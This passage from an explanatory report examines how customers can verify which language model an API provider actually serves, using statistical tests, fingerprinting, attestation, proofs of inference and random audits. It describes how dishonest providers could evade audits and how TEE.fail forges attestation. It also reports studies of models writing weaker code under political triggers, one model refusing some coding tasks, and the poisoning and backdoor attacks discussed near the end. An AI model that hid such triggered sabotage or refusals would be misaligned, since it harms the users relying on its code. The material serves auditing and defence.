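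The 1/*q*² rule applies to tests that compare overall frequencies when the two models' answers overlap heavily. If the substitute often gives answers that the promised model almost never gives, each of those answers is strong evidence, and the number of requests needed grows more like 1/*q*. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* uses a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For a substitute of a different size from the same family, the test needed about 8 requests on average at full substitution and 28 when the substitute handled 30% of requests. For an unrelated model, it needed 17 and 68. The number of requests therefore grew by factors of 3.5 and 4, close to the 3.3 predicted by 1/*q* and well below the 11 predicted by 1/*q*².

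*API-TAIL* (2026) also uses telltale answers, focusing on those to which the reference model assigns the lowest probability. With 200 requests and a substitution rate of only 10%, it detected the main substitutes in 33% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the prompts. However, these substitutes were different models, which are easier to detect than quantized copies of the promised model.

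### How much a dishonest provider can hide

Cai and colleagues were pessimistic about all methods that use only text. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers to tell original models from their 8-bit copies, and the classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy and different sizes within a family with about 80%.

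The MMD test did little better on the smaller 8-bit models, where its power was usually near 5%. It worked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but when the researchers mixed the answers so that 20% came from the 8-bit copy, its power also dropped to about 5%, in line with the squared rule.

Asking a model for its name was an easy test to defeat. When a system prompt claimed that models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba were Llama, they usually gave Llama as their name. Answers to questions about size or precision were correct less than 5% of the time, even without such a prompt.

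In these findings, 8-bit copies are the hardest to detect, but they often do little harm. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B solved 88.4% of a set of school mathematics problems at full precision and 87.5% at eight bits. The smaller Llama 3 8B lost more on a harder set, falling from 20.4% to 15.2%. A provider can therefore sometimes hide a loss that matters, but the substitutions that save the most money, such as replacing a large model with a small one from another family, are also the easiest to detect.

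The more serious objection is that a provider can recognize the audit. It could send known benchmark questions to the promised model and answer everything else with a cheaper one. No analysis of the benchmark answers would reveal the substitution, because the promised model produced them.

Auditors can make it harder for a provider to recognize their test prompts. Zhu and colleagues draw their prompts from real conversations, though they have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Miao assumes that a relay will recognize some audit prompts. So that the rest still count, the method computes a p-value for each prompt and combines them with a formula in which a very small value outweighs many ordinary ones. If 19 prompts have p-values of 0.5 and one has 0.0001, the combined value is about 0.002, still low enough for an alarm. A company can go further and test with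 its own everyday requests, because a provider that answers all of those with the promised model has delivered what the company paid for.

Everyday coding requests often come late in a long conversation, where statistical tests can raise false alarms. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a test like Gao's, which compares answers with fresh reference samples, flagged genuine models that were continuing long conversations. It did so for all nine models tested, in 55% to 100% of trials. Models tend to imitate text already in the conversation, including text that another model wrote. A dishonest relay could exploit this by letting the promised model write the first few answers and then switching to a substitute. Auditors can avoid the false alarms by starting new conversations, but then they don't test how the endpoint behaves late in a session.

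### Identifying a model from single words

Fingerprinting, which the reseller studies used, can also suggest which model is answering. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) does this with one-word answers. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, models strongly favor particular numbers. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

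Bruckner put ten such questions, on topics such as numbers, letters, colors and animals, to 165 models in four languages. The survey took 326,047 requests and cost $34.44. To compare two fingerprints, the method measures how far apart the answer frequencies are for each question, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, and averages the results. Two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, compared with 0.46 for answers from two different models.

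With all 40 combinations of question and language, the method can be set to a threshold where it wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, both error rates are 10.6%. These rates are good for a test that costs a few cents at most, but too high to justify accusing anyone. If 5% of a marketplace's endpoints were fake, only about 40% of the endpoints that the full test rejected would be fake.

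The method needs no weights, so customers can test a resold closed model by comparing its fingerprint with that of the developer's own service. This comparison can't show that the developer's service is what the developer claims. The impostors in Bruckner's trials were different models, so the error rates are weak evidence of how well the method detects quantized copies.

Fingerprints of the same model also differed between hosting companies. The distance was typically 0.23, and for 10 of 34 pairs it was within the range normally found between different models. Bruckner lists innocent explanations, including updated weights and openly permitted quantization. The survey also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two samples of one model usually are.

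The method does not cover the growing number of models that must reason before answering, because the word they answer with depends on hidden text. The lowest effort setting for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is "low", so customers probably can't get the immediate answer that the fingerprint requires.

Fingerprints can also perform worse on new models than on the ones used to develop them. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a method for recognizing model families from the number of input tokens an endpoint reports for a given text. The method worked perfectly on the pairs of models used to design it. It could be applied to only half of the new pairs, and among those it recognized only half of the related models. A customer choosing a fingerprinting tool should ask how it performed on models its designers had not seen.

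### Watching log-probabilities for changes

To detect changes over time, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use about the smallest request possible. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in return, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These numbers fluctuate slightly between requests because of rounding, so the researchers repeat the request and average. The difference between two periods is:

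*S* = average over all tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

They then shuffle the requests between the two periods, as in the MMD test, to see how large *S* could be by chance.

The upload handler example shows why this method is so sensitive. Suppose quantization moves the three probabilities from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.67, 0.28 and 0.05. The log-probabilities then move from −0.36, −1.39 and −3.00 to −0.40, −1.27 and −3.00, and *S* is about 0.05. If rounding makes each average uncertain by 0.01, a few dozen requests could reveal the change. Detecting a change of the same size by counting safe lines took about 2,000 handlers, with 85% power.

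In laboratory tests on five open-weight models, the method could often detect a single step of extra training on one conversation. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. The MMD test would cost $146 and a small set of multiple-choice algebra questions would cost $332, and both were less accurate.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, but companies that mainly host such models ran at least three-quarters of the endpoints. The researchers found no suspected changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

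These counts include only large changes. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues ignored any change with *S* below 1.0, the value at which a typical token becomes 2.7 times more or less likely. They would not have counted the quantized copy in the example, which had an *S* of 0.05.

The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether a change came from a new model or a new graphics card. In one case, however, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a trivial change in how the host converted tokens to text.

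Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Providers can stop returning them or restrict very short requests at any time. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by a partly overlapping team, presents B3IT, a method that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. B3IT looks for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable.

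Suppose two tokens both have a score of 2.00 and an update raises one of them to 2.01. At temperature 1, the probability of that token rises from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, so the endpoint goes from returning a mixture of both tokens to returning practically only one. If the tokens are not tied before the update, lowering the temperature makes a small change harder to detect, because the endpoint returns the leading token every time both before and after it.

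To find border inputs, the researchers send many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, but limited precision and rounding differences make near-ties fairly common. Within 2,000 prompts, they found at least one border input on 76% of 131 endpoints, or 78% after allowing some models a little reasoning. A border input for one model usually doesn't work for another.

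To monitor an endpoint, B3IT records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then checks each input with three new requests. If two words are perfectly tied, an unchanged endpoint gives the same word three times in a row 25% of the time, so a single input is unreliable. All five inputs give such repeats by chance in only about one in a thousand checks. In the laboratory, hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices cost $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method, the MMD test at temperature zero, cost $67 and was slightly less accurate. The claim that B3IT costs a thirtieth as much is based on this comparison.

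Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which they could confirm. According to Together's public list of changes, the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B on January 29, 2026. A customer who had not read the list would have kept requesting Mistral 7B and received code from a model they had not chosen.

### Repeated checks without repeated false alarms

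Frequent checks cause the same problem with false alarms as daily benchmarks. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes it slower to detect real changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off in general terms.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which uses e-values to limit false alarms over repeated checks. An e-value works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets, at fair odds, that the endpoint has changed. If it hasn't, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, no matter how many bets there are. Setting the alarm at $20 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, while letting several weak signs of change in a row add up to an alarm.

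Every few hours, the system sends a fixed set of prompts, 800 short requests in all. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far the new lists are from those of a baseline:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between old and new answers) − (average distance among old answers) − (average distance among new answers)

Like the MMD, this statistic is near zero if nothing has changed. After an alarm, the latest answers become the new baseline. Every endpoint gets the same prompts, so there is no need to search for new ones after a change, whereas B3IT may need to.

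Most of the developers work at Project VAIL, the company behind the system. In their trials, they changed a model's family, version, inference software or precision, and each change set off an alarm at the next check. One trial replaced a 16-bit Qwen2.5 14B with an 8-bit copy, the type of change that Cai's classifiers could not detect. The system took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The paper gives examples of each type of change rather than detection rates, so it doesn't show how often the system would miss an 8-bit copy of some other model.

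### Difference is not decline

An alarm from any of these tests shows that the answers differ, but not whether they have become worse. In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change in Kimi K2's answers at the host Parasail. The model itself had not changed. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier.

DeepInfra's endpoint for the same model was so unstable in November 2025 that nearly every check set off an alarm. But in Moonshot's test that month, DeepInfra formatted all of the model's tool calls correctly, so the alarms would have been a poor reason for a developer who needs working tool calls to switch providers.

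Gao and colleagues compared the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their scores on programming problems. The MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in those differences. A large MMD therefore makes a loss of quality more likely, but some pairs with a large MMD scored almost the same, often because both endpoints wrote mostly wrong code in different ways.

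These tests can also miss a decline. A request for one token after the letter "x" bypasses the coding tool, so log-probability tracking and B3IT would have missed the fault in Claude Code that began discarding the model's earlier reasoning in March 2026. A test of the first token also cannot detect an error that appears only after thousands of tokens, and a router that edits one tool call in a thousand would leave the average answer practically unchanged.

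Rare harmful behavior is even harder to detect. If a model writes unsafe upload handlers only when the prompt mentions a particular company, and one in 10,000 of the prompts an auditor might choose does so, a test with 200 random prompts would include such a prompt only about 2% of the time. Even then, one odd answer among 200 would rarely set off an alarm. If somebody adds this behavior to a model already in service, the change to the weights might also shift the answer to "x", and a monitor could detect that shift. But if the promised weights had the behavior from the start, comparing the model's answers with the reference model's or with last week's would not reveal it, because those answers come from models with the same behavior.

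## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs of inference

Statistical tests use a provider's answers to infer what it runs. A cooperating provider can also offer evidence about the computation itself. With remote attestation, a chip in the provider's machine signs a report of the software loaded there. With a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider shows mathematically that specific weights produced a given answer from a given prompt. Customers can check either kind of evidence without having the weights, and unlike the model name in a signed answer, neither depends only on the provider's word.

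### How a machine attests to its model

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to prevent the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. Intel's TDX feature, available on recent servers, can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to GPUs. Cai and colleagues found text-only tests easy to evade and proposed this kind of hardware as a practical alternative.

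Suppose the company hosting the model behind the upload handler uses such a machine. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it is about to run. This hash, called the launch measurement, covers the operating system and the inference program, but not the weights, which the program reads from disk afterwards. Anyone who controls the disk could swap the weights without changing the measurement.

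Tinfoil (2026), which sells access to models in such hardware, describes its solution in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. Tinfoil splits the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, hashes those hashes in groups of 128, and repeats the grouping until a single root hash remains. For 140 gigabytes of weights, this takes about 34 million blocks and four rounds of grouping. The root hash goes into the operating system's startup instructions, which the launch measurement includes, so the measurement fixes the weights before the machine loads them. Whenever the inference program reads a block, the operating system checks it against the root hash and returns an error if it doesn't match.

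By Tinfoil's own measurements, the stored hashes make the files about 0.8% larger, and loading them from a fast disk takes about 80% longer. Loading normally happens only when the server starts, and the model then runs at full speed.

The processor next puts the measurement into a report. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe the steps on Intel hardware. The software in the virtual machine can add its own data to the report, including the GPU's separate report on its firmware and security mode. The processor attaches a check value, and an isolated Intel program verifies it and signs the report with a key that Intel has certified. The customer's client can then make these comparisons:

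| Item in the reports | What the client compares it with |
|---|---|
| Hash of the software | The hash from building the published source code |
| Root hash of the weights | The root hash computed from the downloaded weights |
| State of the GPU | NVIDIA's published values |
| Random number | The number the client sent, to rule out an old report |
| Hash of an encryption key | The key used for the connection |

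The comparison in the top row needs a reproducible build. Without one, customers could tell that the software had stayed the same but not what it did.

The encryption key links the answers to the machine. The software creates the key inside the protected area, so the operator can't read the traffic, and the client sends the request only after the reports have passed. A router that only forwards the encrypted messages can't replace `secure_filename` unnoticed, but one that checks the reports and opens the encrypted connection itself can read and change the code.

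PAL\*M extends the same idea from machines to single tasks. Its reports can cover the hashes of a task's inputs and outputs, so one report could link a model, a prompt and an upload handler. It can also attest that a quantized copy came from a particular original. Attestation added less than 11% to the time of common operations on an Intel server with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

### What a closed-model provider could prove

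A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish their root hash. Customers could then verify "that they're getting the same model every time", as Tinfoil puts it, but not that the model is good, or even that it is the one the developer announced.

This would still let customers check a promise such as Anthropic's not to change the weights behind a model ID. They would also see when the provider changed its inference software, because that changes the launch measurement, but they could not tell whether the update was harmless unless the provider published the code.

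PAL\*M could link the hash to some evidence of quality, because it can also attest to evaluations. A developer could prove that the model with this hash achieved a certain score on a coding benchmark, without revealing the weights.

Anthropic has described a design for confidential inference in which a keyserver determines which machines are trusted, so customers must trust whoever runs it. The company says it is exploring versions in which outside parties validate the code and manage their own keyservers.

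### How much speed it costs

The hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, which takes time. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with and without this protection on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a well-configured server loses about 1% to 3% of its speed, compared with 30% to 40% with standard software.

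Most of the larger loss comes from the many small instructions that the processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In one test, the program vLLM sent about 185 instructions for each round of new tokens, and the delays added 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5, cutting speed by a third. Sending the instructions in one bundle removes most of this delay.

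With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them causes a performance loss that bundling can't remove. For a model with 229 billion parameters, the loss was about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. It was larger for short answers. On eight GPUs, it was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens, roughly the length of a short upload handler, and a few percent for 2,048 tokens. Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and assumed the hardware was secure.

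### What a valid report leaves open

A customer who relies on attestation trusts the measured software, and trusts Intel and NVIDIA to design their chips correctly and protect their signing keys. An attestation report would have been valid even for the Anthropic software that sometimes discarded the most likely token.

A matching root hash doesn't guarantee full precision, because inference software can read the promised 16-bit weights from disk and round them to eight bits before using them. The customer also has to check the measured settings. An intruder who exploits a bug in the running software could still change its behavior after the launch measurement.

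### TEE.fail and the owner of the machine

Attestation is meant to protect customers from the machine's operator, but the operator often has physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker with physical access can defeat this protection with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server whose status was fully trusted. With that key, they could sign reports for any software, whether or not it ran in protected hardware.

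They also presented an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own. In one demonstration, a language model application passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. A dishonest host could do the same with the upload handler. The client would see the right hashes and valid signatures for the promised model while the host ran a cheaper one or edited the code.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also control the operating system kernel. This is an obstacle for an intruder but not for a company that owns the server. A provider that rents its machines from a large cloud company would need help from someone inside the data center. How much weight a customer gives an attestation report should therefore depend a good deal on who owns the machine.

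Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason AMD plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot repair current processors with an update.

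*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that a real fix needs new hardware and that waiting for it is unrealistic. It proposes instead that organizations vouch for individual machines. Some services have begun to check that a processor sits in a known data center, or to accept only processors on an approved list. These measures make the attack harder, but customers must then trust whoever vouches for the data center as well as the chip maker.

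### Checking a calculation without repeating it

A cryptographic proof lets the customer check an answer without relying on protected hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value (such as the root hash described above) that binds it to one set of weights. For each request, it then produces a proof that the committed weights, applied to this prompt, give this answer. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer, and needs neither the weights nor a powerful computer to do so.

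Such checks can be much cheaper than the original calculation. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the provider claims this product:

| Weights *W* | Inputs *X* | Claimed result *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, 4 | 7, 10 |
| 0, 3 | 5, 2 | 15, 6 |

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 8, and adds 3 times the top row of *Y* to 8 times the bottom row, which gives (141, 78). Combining the rows of *W* in the same way gives (6, 27), and multiplying that by *X* also gives (141, 78), so the claim passes. If the provider had changed the 15 to 16, the combined row of *Y* would begin with 149, and the check would fail. To make several errors cancel out, the provider would have to guess the random numbers in advance. Multiplying two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns takes 125 billion multiplications, while this check takes 75 million.

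A practical proof system applies related checks to every step of the model. The provider commits to its intermediate results as well as its weights, and the random numbers used in the checks come from hashes of these commitments, so the provider can't adjust its results to suit them. The customer doesn't have to take part while the provider builds the proof. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim.

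Proofs need exact arithmetic, so the rounding differences described earlier are a problem. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) solves this by replacing the model with an integer version in which the inputs fix every rounding step. The provider must then serve that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's most likely token matches the ordinary 16-bit model's at only 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. A customer would want similar results for code before accepting the integer version.

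A proof can catch some faults that attestation misses. If the software discards the most likely token by mistake, the answer no longer follows from the defined calculation, and an honest provider can't produce a valid proof for it.

### From minutes per token to cents per request

In 2024, the research system zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one pass through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, 2026). A model makes one pass for each new token, so proving every pass separately would have taken more than six minutes per token.

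*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) avoids this by proving that the finished answer is correct instead of repeating the whole generation process inside the proof. It handles 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raises the maximum to 1,855 tokens per minute. Checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

Proving speed depends heavily on the setup. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), DeepProve's software took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads to prove 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2, or about nine tokens per minute. Short texts are less efficient to prove than long ones, and 128 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as 16.

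Two systems from November 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve and MoonMath.ai's Sable, handle much larger models. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that its answers came from that model. The prototype works with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, but not with Claude. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

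| System | Model | Proving speed | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per pass | One pass |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | The whole answer |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 111 tokens per second | By default, one new token |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 44 tokens per second | The whole answer |

The speeds were measured on different hardware, and FlashProve's is easy to misread. At 111 tokens per second, it takes about nine seconds to process each 1,024-token window, and by default that verifies only the next token. Solberg, whose company develops the rival system, explains that an optional setting covers every token of a stored answer but applies a looser test. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. It also accepts a truncated answer as valid, so a router could remove the last lines of an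 upload handler without the proof revealing it.

Sable proves every token, where the answer ends, and the random draws, which depend on a number the client supplies. For a 4,096-token request, a proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so the same request without a proof would cost roughly 0.15 cents. The proof is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

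A company could do this for an upload handler, but less easily for the hundreds of requests in a long coding session. Those requests also often contain large parts of a codebase, and the longest text Solberg tested was 16,384 tokens.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are only about 19 megabytes. Anthropic's researchers used the proof checker Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol, but not its implementation.

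Neither system proves inference for the services that customers of closed models buy today, which use ordinary number formats, hidden instructions and hidden reasoning. *FlashProve-Next*, by an independent researcher, aims to do so without changing the provider's software. Its main reported proof took 450 seconds and covers a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The mathematical argument that its faster version reveals no secrets is incomplete.

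### Opening only part of the calculation

Anchuri and colleagues save time by checking only a small part of each calculation. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers, and the verifier picks a few random paths through the model, from the answer back to the prompt. The provider reveals the numbers and weights along those paths, and the verifier checks that they are consistent with each other. For Llama 2 7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and verification 12.4 milliseconds.

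The method relies on different models producing clearly different intermediate numbers. Experiments supported this assumption, and several attempts to forge a convincing calculation failed, but that does not rule out a cleverer forgery. A quantized copy might also be harder to detect than an unrelated model, because its numbers stay close to the original's. Every check also reveals some of the weights, which is a drawback for closed models.

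Because one check gives only limited assurance, the authors recommend the method for repeated audits in which a provider pays a penalty when caught.

### Auditing requests at random

Providers can also save effort by proving only a few of their answers, chosen at random as in Cankaya's re-running checks. If a provider mishandles 5% of requests and every check is conclusive, the probability that 60 checks all miss the problem is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so the auditor catches at least one mishandled request about 95% of the time. Sixty checks work about as well for a million requests as for ten thousand.

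In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) built an auditing system on this principle. The provider publishes a commitment to its model and records the probabilities behind every token it generates. With each answer, it sends the customer a hash of the record. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals its identity only after receiving the answer. The provider must then prove how far the recorded probabilities are from those of the promised model at full precision. Recording slows the service by no more than about 1%.

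One distance the system uses is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the upload handler, the promised model gives the three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A quantized copy that gives them 0.67, 0.28 and 0.05 is at a distance of 0.03, and a smaller model that gives them 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 is at 0.10. The researchers measure the share of tokens with a distance above 0.1. When the promised model was Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, the share was 0.017% for that model, 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% for Llama 3 8B.

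To avoid accusing honest providers, the system flags a request only when an unusually large share of its tokens exceeds the limit. It therefore misses many mishandled requests. If one check detects a mishandled request with probability *d*, the earlier formula for *k* random checks of a provider that mishandles a share *p* of requests becomes:

1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)^*k*

The table applies this formula to a provider that mishandles 5% of requests, using detection rates from the researchers' mathematics prompts.

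| What the provider does | Detected by one check | Detected by 60 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything, with a conclusive check | 100% | 95% | 59 |
| Replaces Llama 3 70B with Llama 3 8B | 42% | 72% | 142 |
| Runs Qwen3-32B at 8 bits | 1.3% | 4% | About 4,600 |

Guo and colleagues use a similar example, in which a provider mishandles 10% of requests and each check detects 1% of those cases. Catching the provider then takes about 3,000 audits, which is still very few for a service with millions of requests a day. They estimate that the check wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000 honestly handled requests, but they extrapolated this figure from tests on only a few thousand requests.

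The prototype's proofs also come from a TEE rather than from cryptography. It reruns audited requests in a protected Intel processor, so a provider that could forge Intel's attestation reports could also forge the audit results. The reruns are 400 to 900 times slower than normal inference.

Random audits make routine cheating unprofitable. Suppose a provider handles a million requests a day and sends 5% of them to a cheaper model, saving a tenth of a cent on each. It gains $50 a day, but 60 conclusive random checks a day would expose it on most days. Losing customers would cost almost any provider far more than it gained.

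As with re-running, random checks are weak against sabotage. To have a 95% chance of finding one altered answer in a million, an auditor would have to check 950,000 of them. Even that many checks would fail if the saboteur altered code only for one company's account and the auditor used a different one. IMMACULATE assumes that providers cheat for money, do so on at least a tenth of requests, and can't distinguish auditors from other customers.

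The company that receives the upload handler would therefore need a proof of that particular answer. In IMMACULATE, customers can request an audit until the provider deletes its records, and the hash they received prevents the provider from rewriting those records. An exact proof like Sable's would work better here, because one altered token among 300 might barely change IMMACULATE's score. A valid exact proof would show that the promised model produced every token, including any unsafe line the model itself generated.

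## Examining the code for malicious or weakened content

The promised model may write an unsafe upload handler because it learned insecure patterns from public code, or because someone trained it to write flaws under particular conditions. Customers can find such flaws by testing the model on many prompts or by examining each program before they release it.

### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

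In 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details in a prompt could make DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write less secure code. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, describes 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. The researchers varied the system prompt by naming a customer, a place or both, for example "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". They ran each task five times with each of 121 system prompts, sending 30,250 prompts in total.

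Another language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

Without any trigger words, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. For an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. CrowdStrike also found significant increases when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning.

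The researchers ran the published weights directly, without any filters that DeepSeek's app or online service might add. The model would therefore have passed both an identity check and a re-run on an auditor's copy.

CrowdStrike said it did not have enough information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training for one narrow purpose has harmful effects elsewhere. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to do so may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things and therefore write worse code for them.

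The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so three or four such gaps among 120 comparisons would be unsurprising. The results for whole topics, such as Uyghurs, are probably more reliable, but CrowdStrike did not publish the rates behind them. For the Western models it tested, it published vulnerability rates only for prompts without triggers, so readers can't tell whether the same phrases affect those models.

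### Attempts to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, reports that one group tried to replicate the finding in four ways and failed each time. In the closest copy of the original design, the group gave the model 20 tasks five times each under two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control. It then tried simpler yes-or-no grading, looked for a general loss of coding ability, and ran 282 samples from an existing security benchmark that grades code with static analysis instead of a language model.

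These tests were too small to refute CrowdStrike's finding. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test with 100 answers per condition would detect the difference only about 28% of the time, and one with 282 per condition would detect it about 64% of the time. In the first attempt, the judge rated about 85% of the control answers as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The group acknowledged that it had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design.

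Two later studies found similar effects in newer models. Booz Allen (2026), a consultancy that works for the US government, tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models repeatedly wrote less secure code, especially when the user appeared to work for the US government. The exception, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

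Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* reports 3,389 test runs, but the researchers could score only 1,016 of them because of refusals. Refusal rates ranged from 2% for Claude to 80% for MiniMax M2.5 on politically sensitive tasks, so the scored programs may not be comparable across models. Booz Allen called for a ban on the Chinese models, although it acknowledged that its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion.

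*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that the company Hirundo tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder in October 2026 and found it 19% more likely to write a hackable application for a US defense contractor than for a Chinese one. The increase is relative, like a rise from 20% to about 24%. Hirundo also reported that the gap disappeared after retraining the model to remove its political alignment. If so, the cause is in the weights. But Hirundo sells this kind of retraining, so an independent replication would be valuable.

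*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 demographic descriptions of their users and found no systematic effect on the security of the code, though the static analyzer it used, Bandit, found almost only minor problems. Adding text to a prompt might also weaken code without any deliberate tampering, since *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models write more vulnerabilities when a request is less clear, complete or consistent. Experiments on triggers therefore need control phrases of similar length and clarity, such as another country's name.

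### Scanning for poisoned models

Attackers can also teach a model to write a particular flaw by poisoning its training data. For example, they could publish many repositories whose upload handlers save files under whatever name the visitor supplies, and hope that a model developer collects them for training. In a plain poisoning attack, the model learns to write the flaw in response to ordinary requests. In a backdoor attack, the bad examples also contain a trigger, such as an unusual comment, and the model writes the flaw mainly when that trigger appears.

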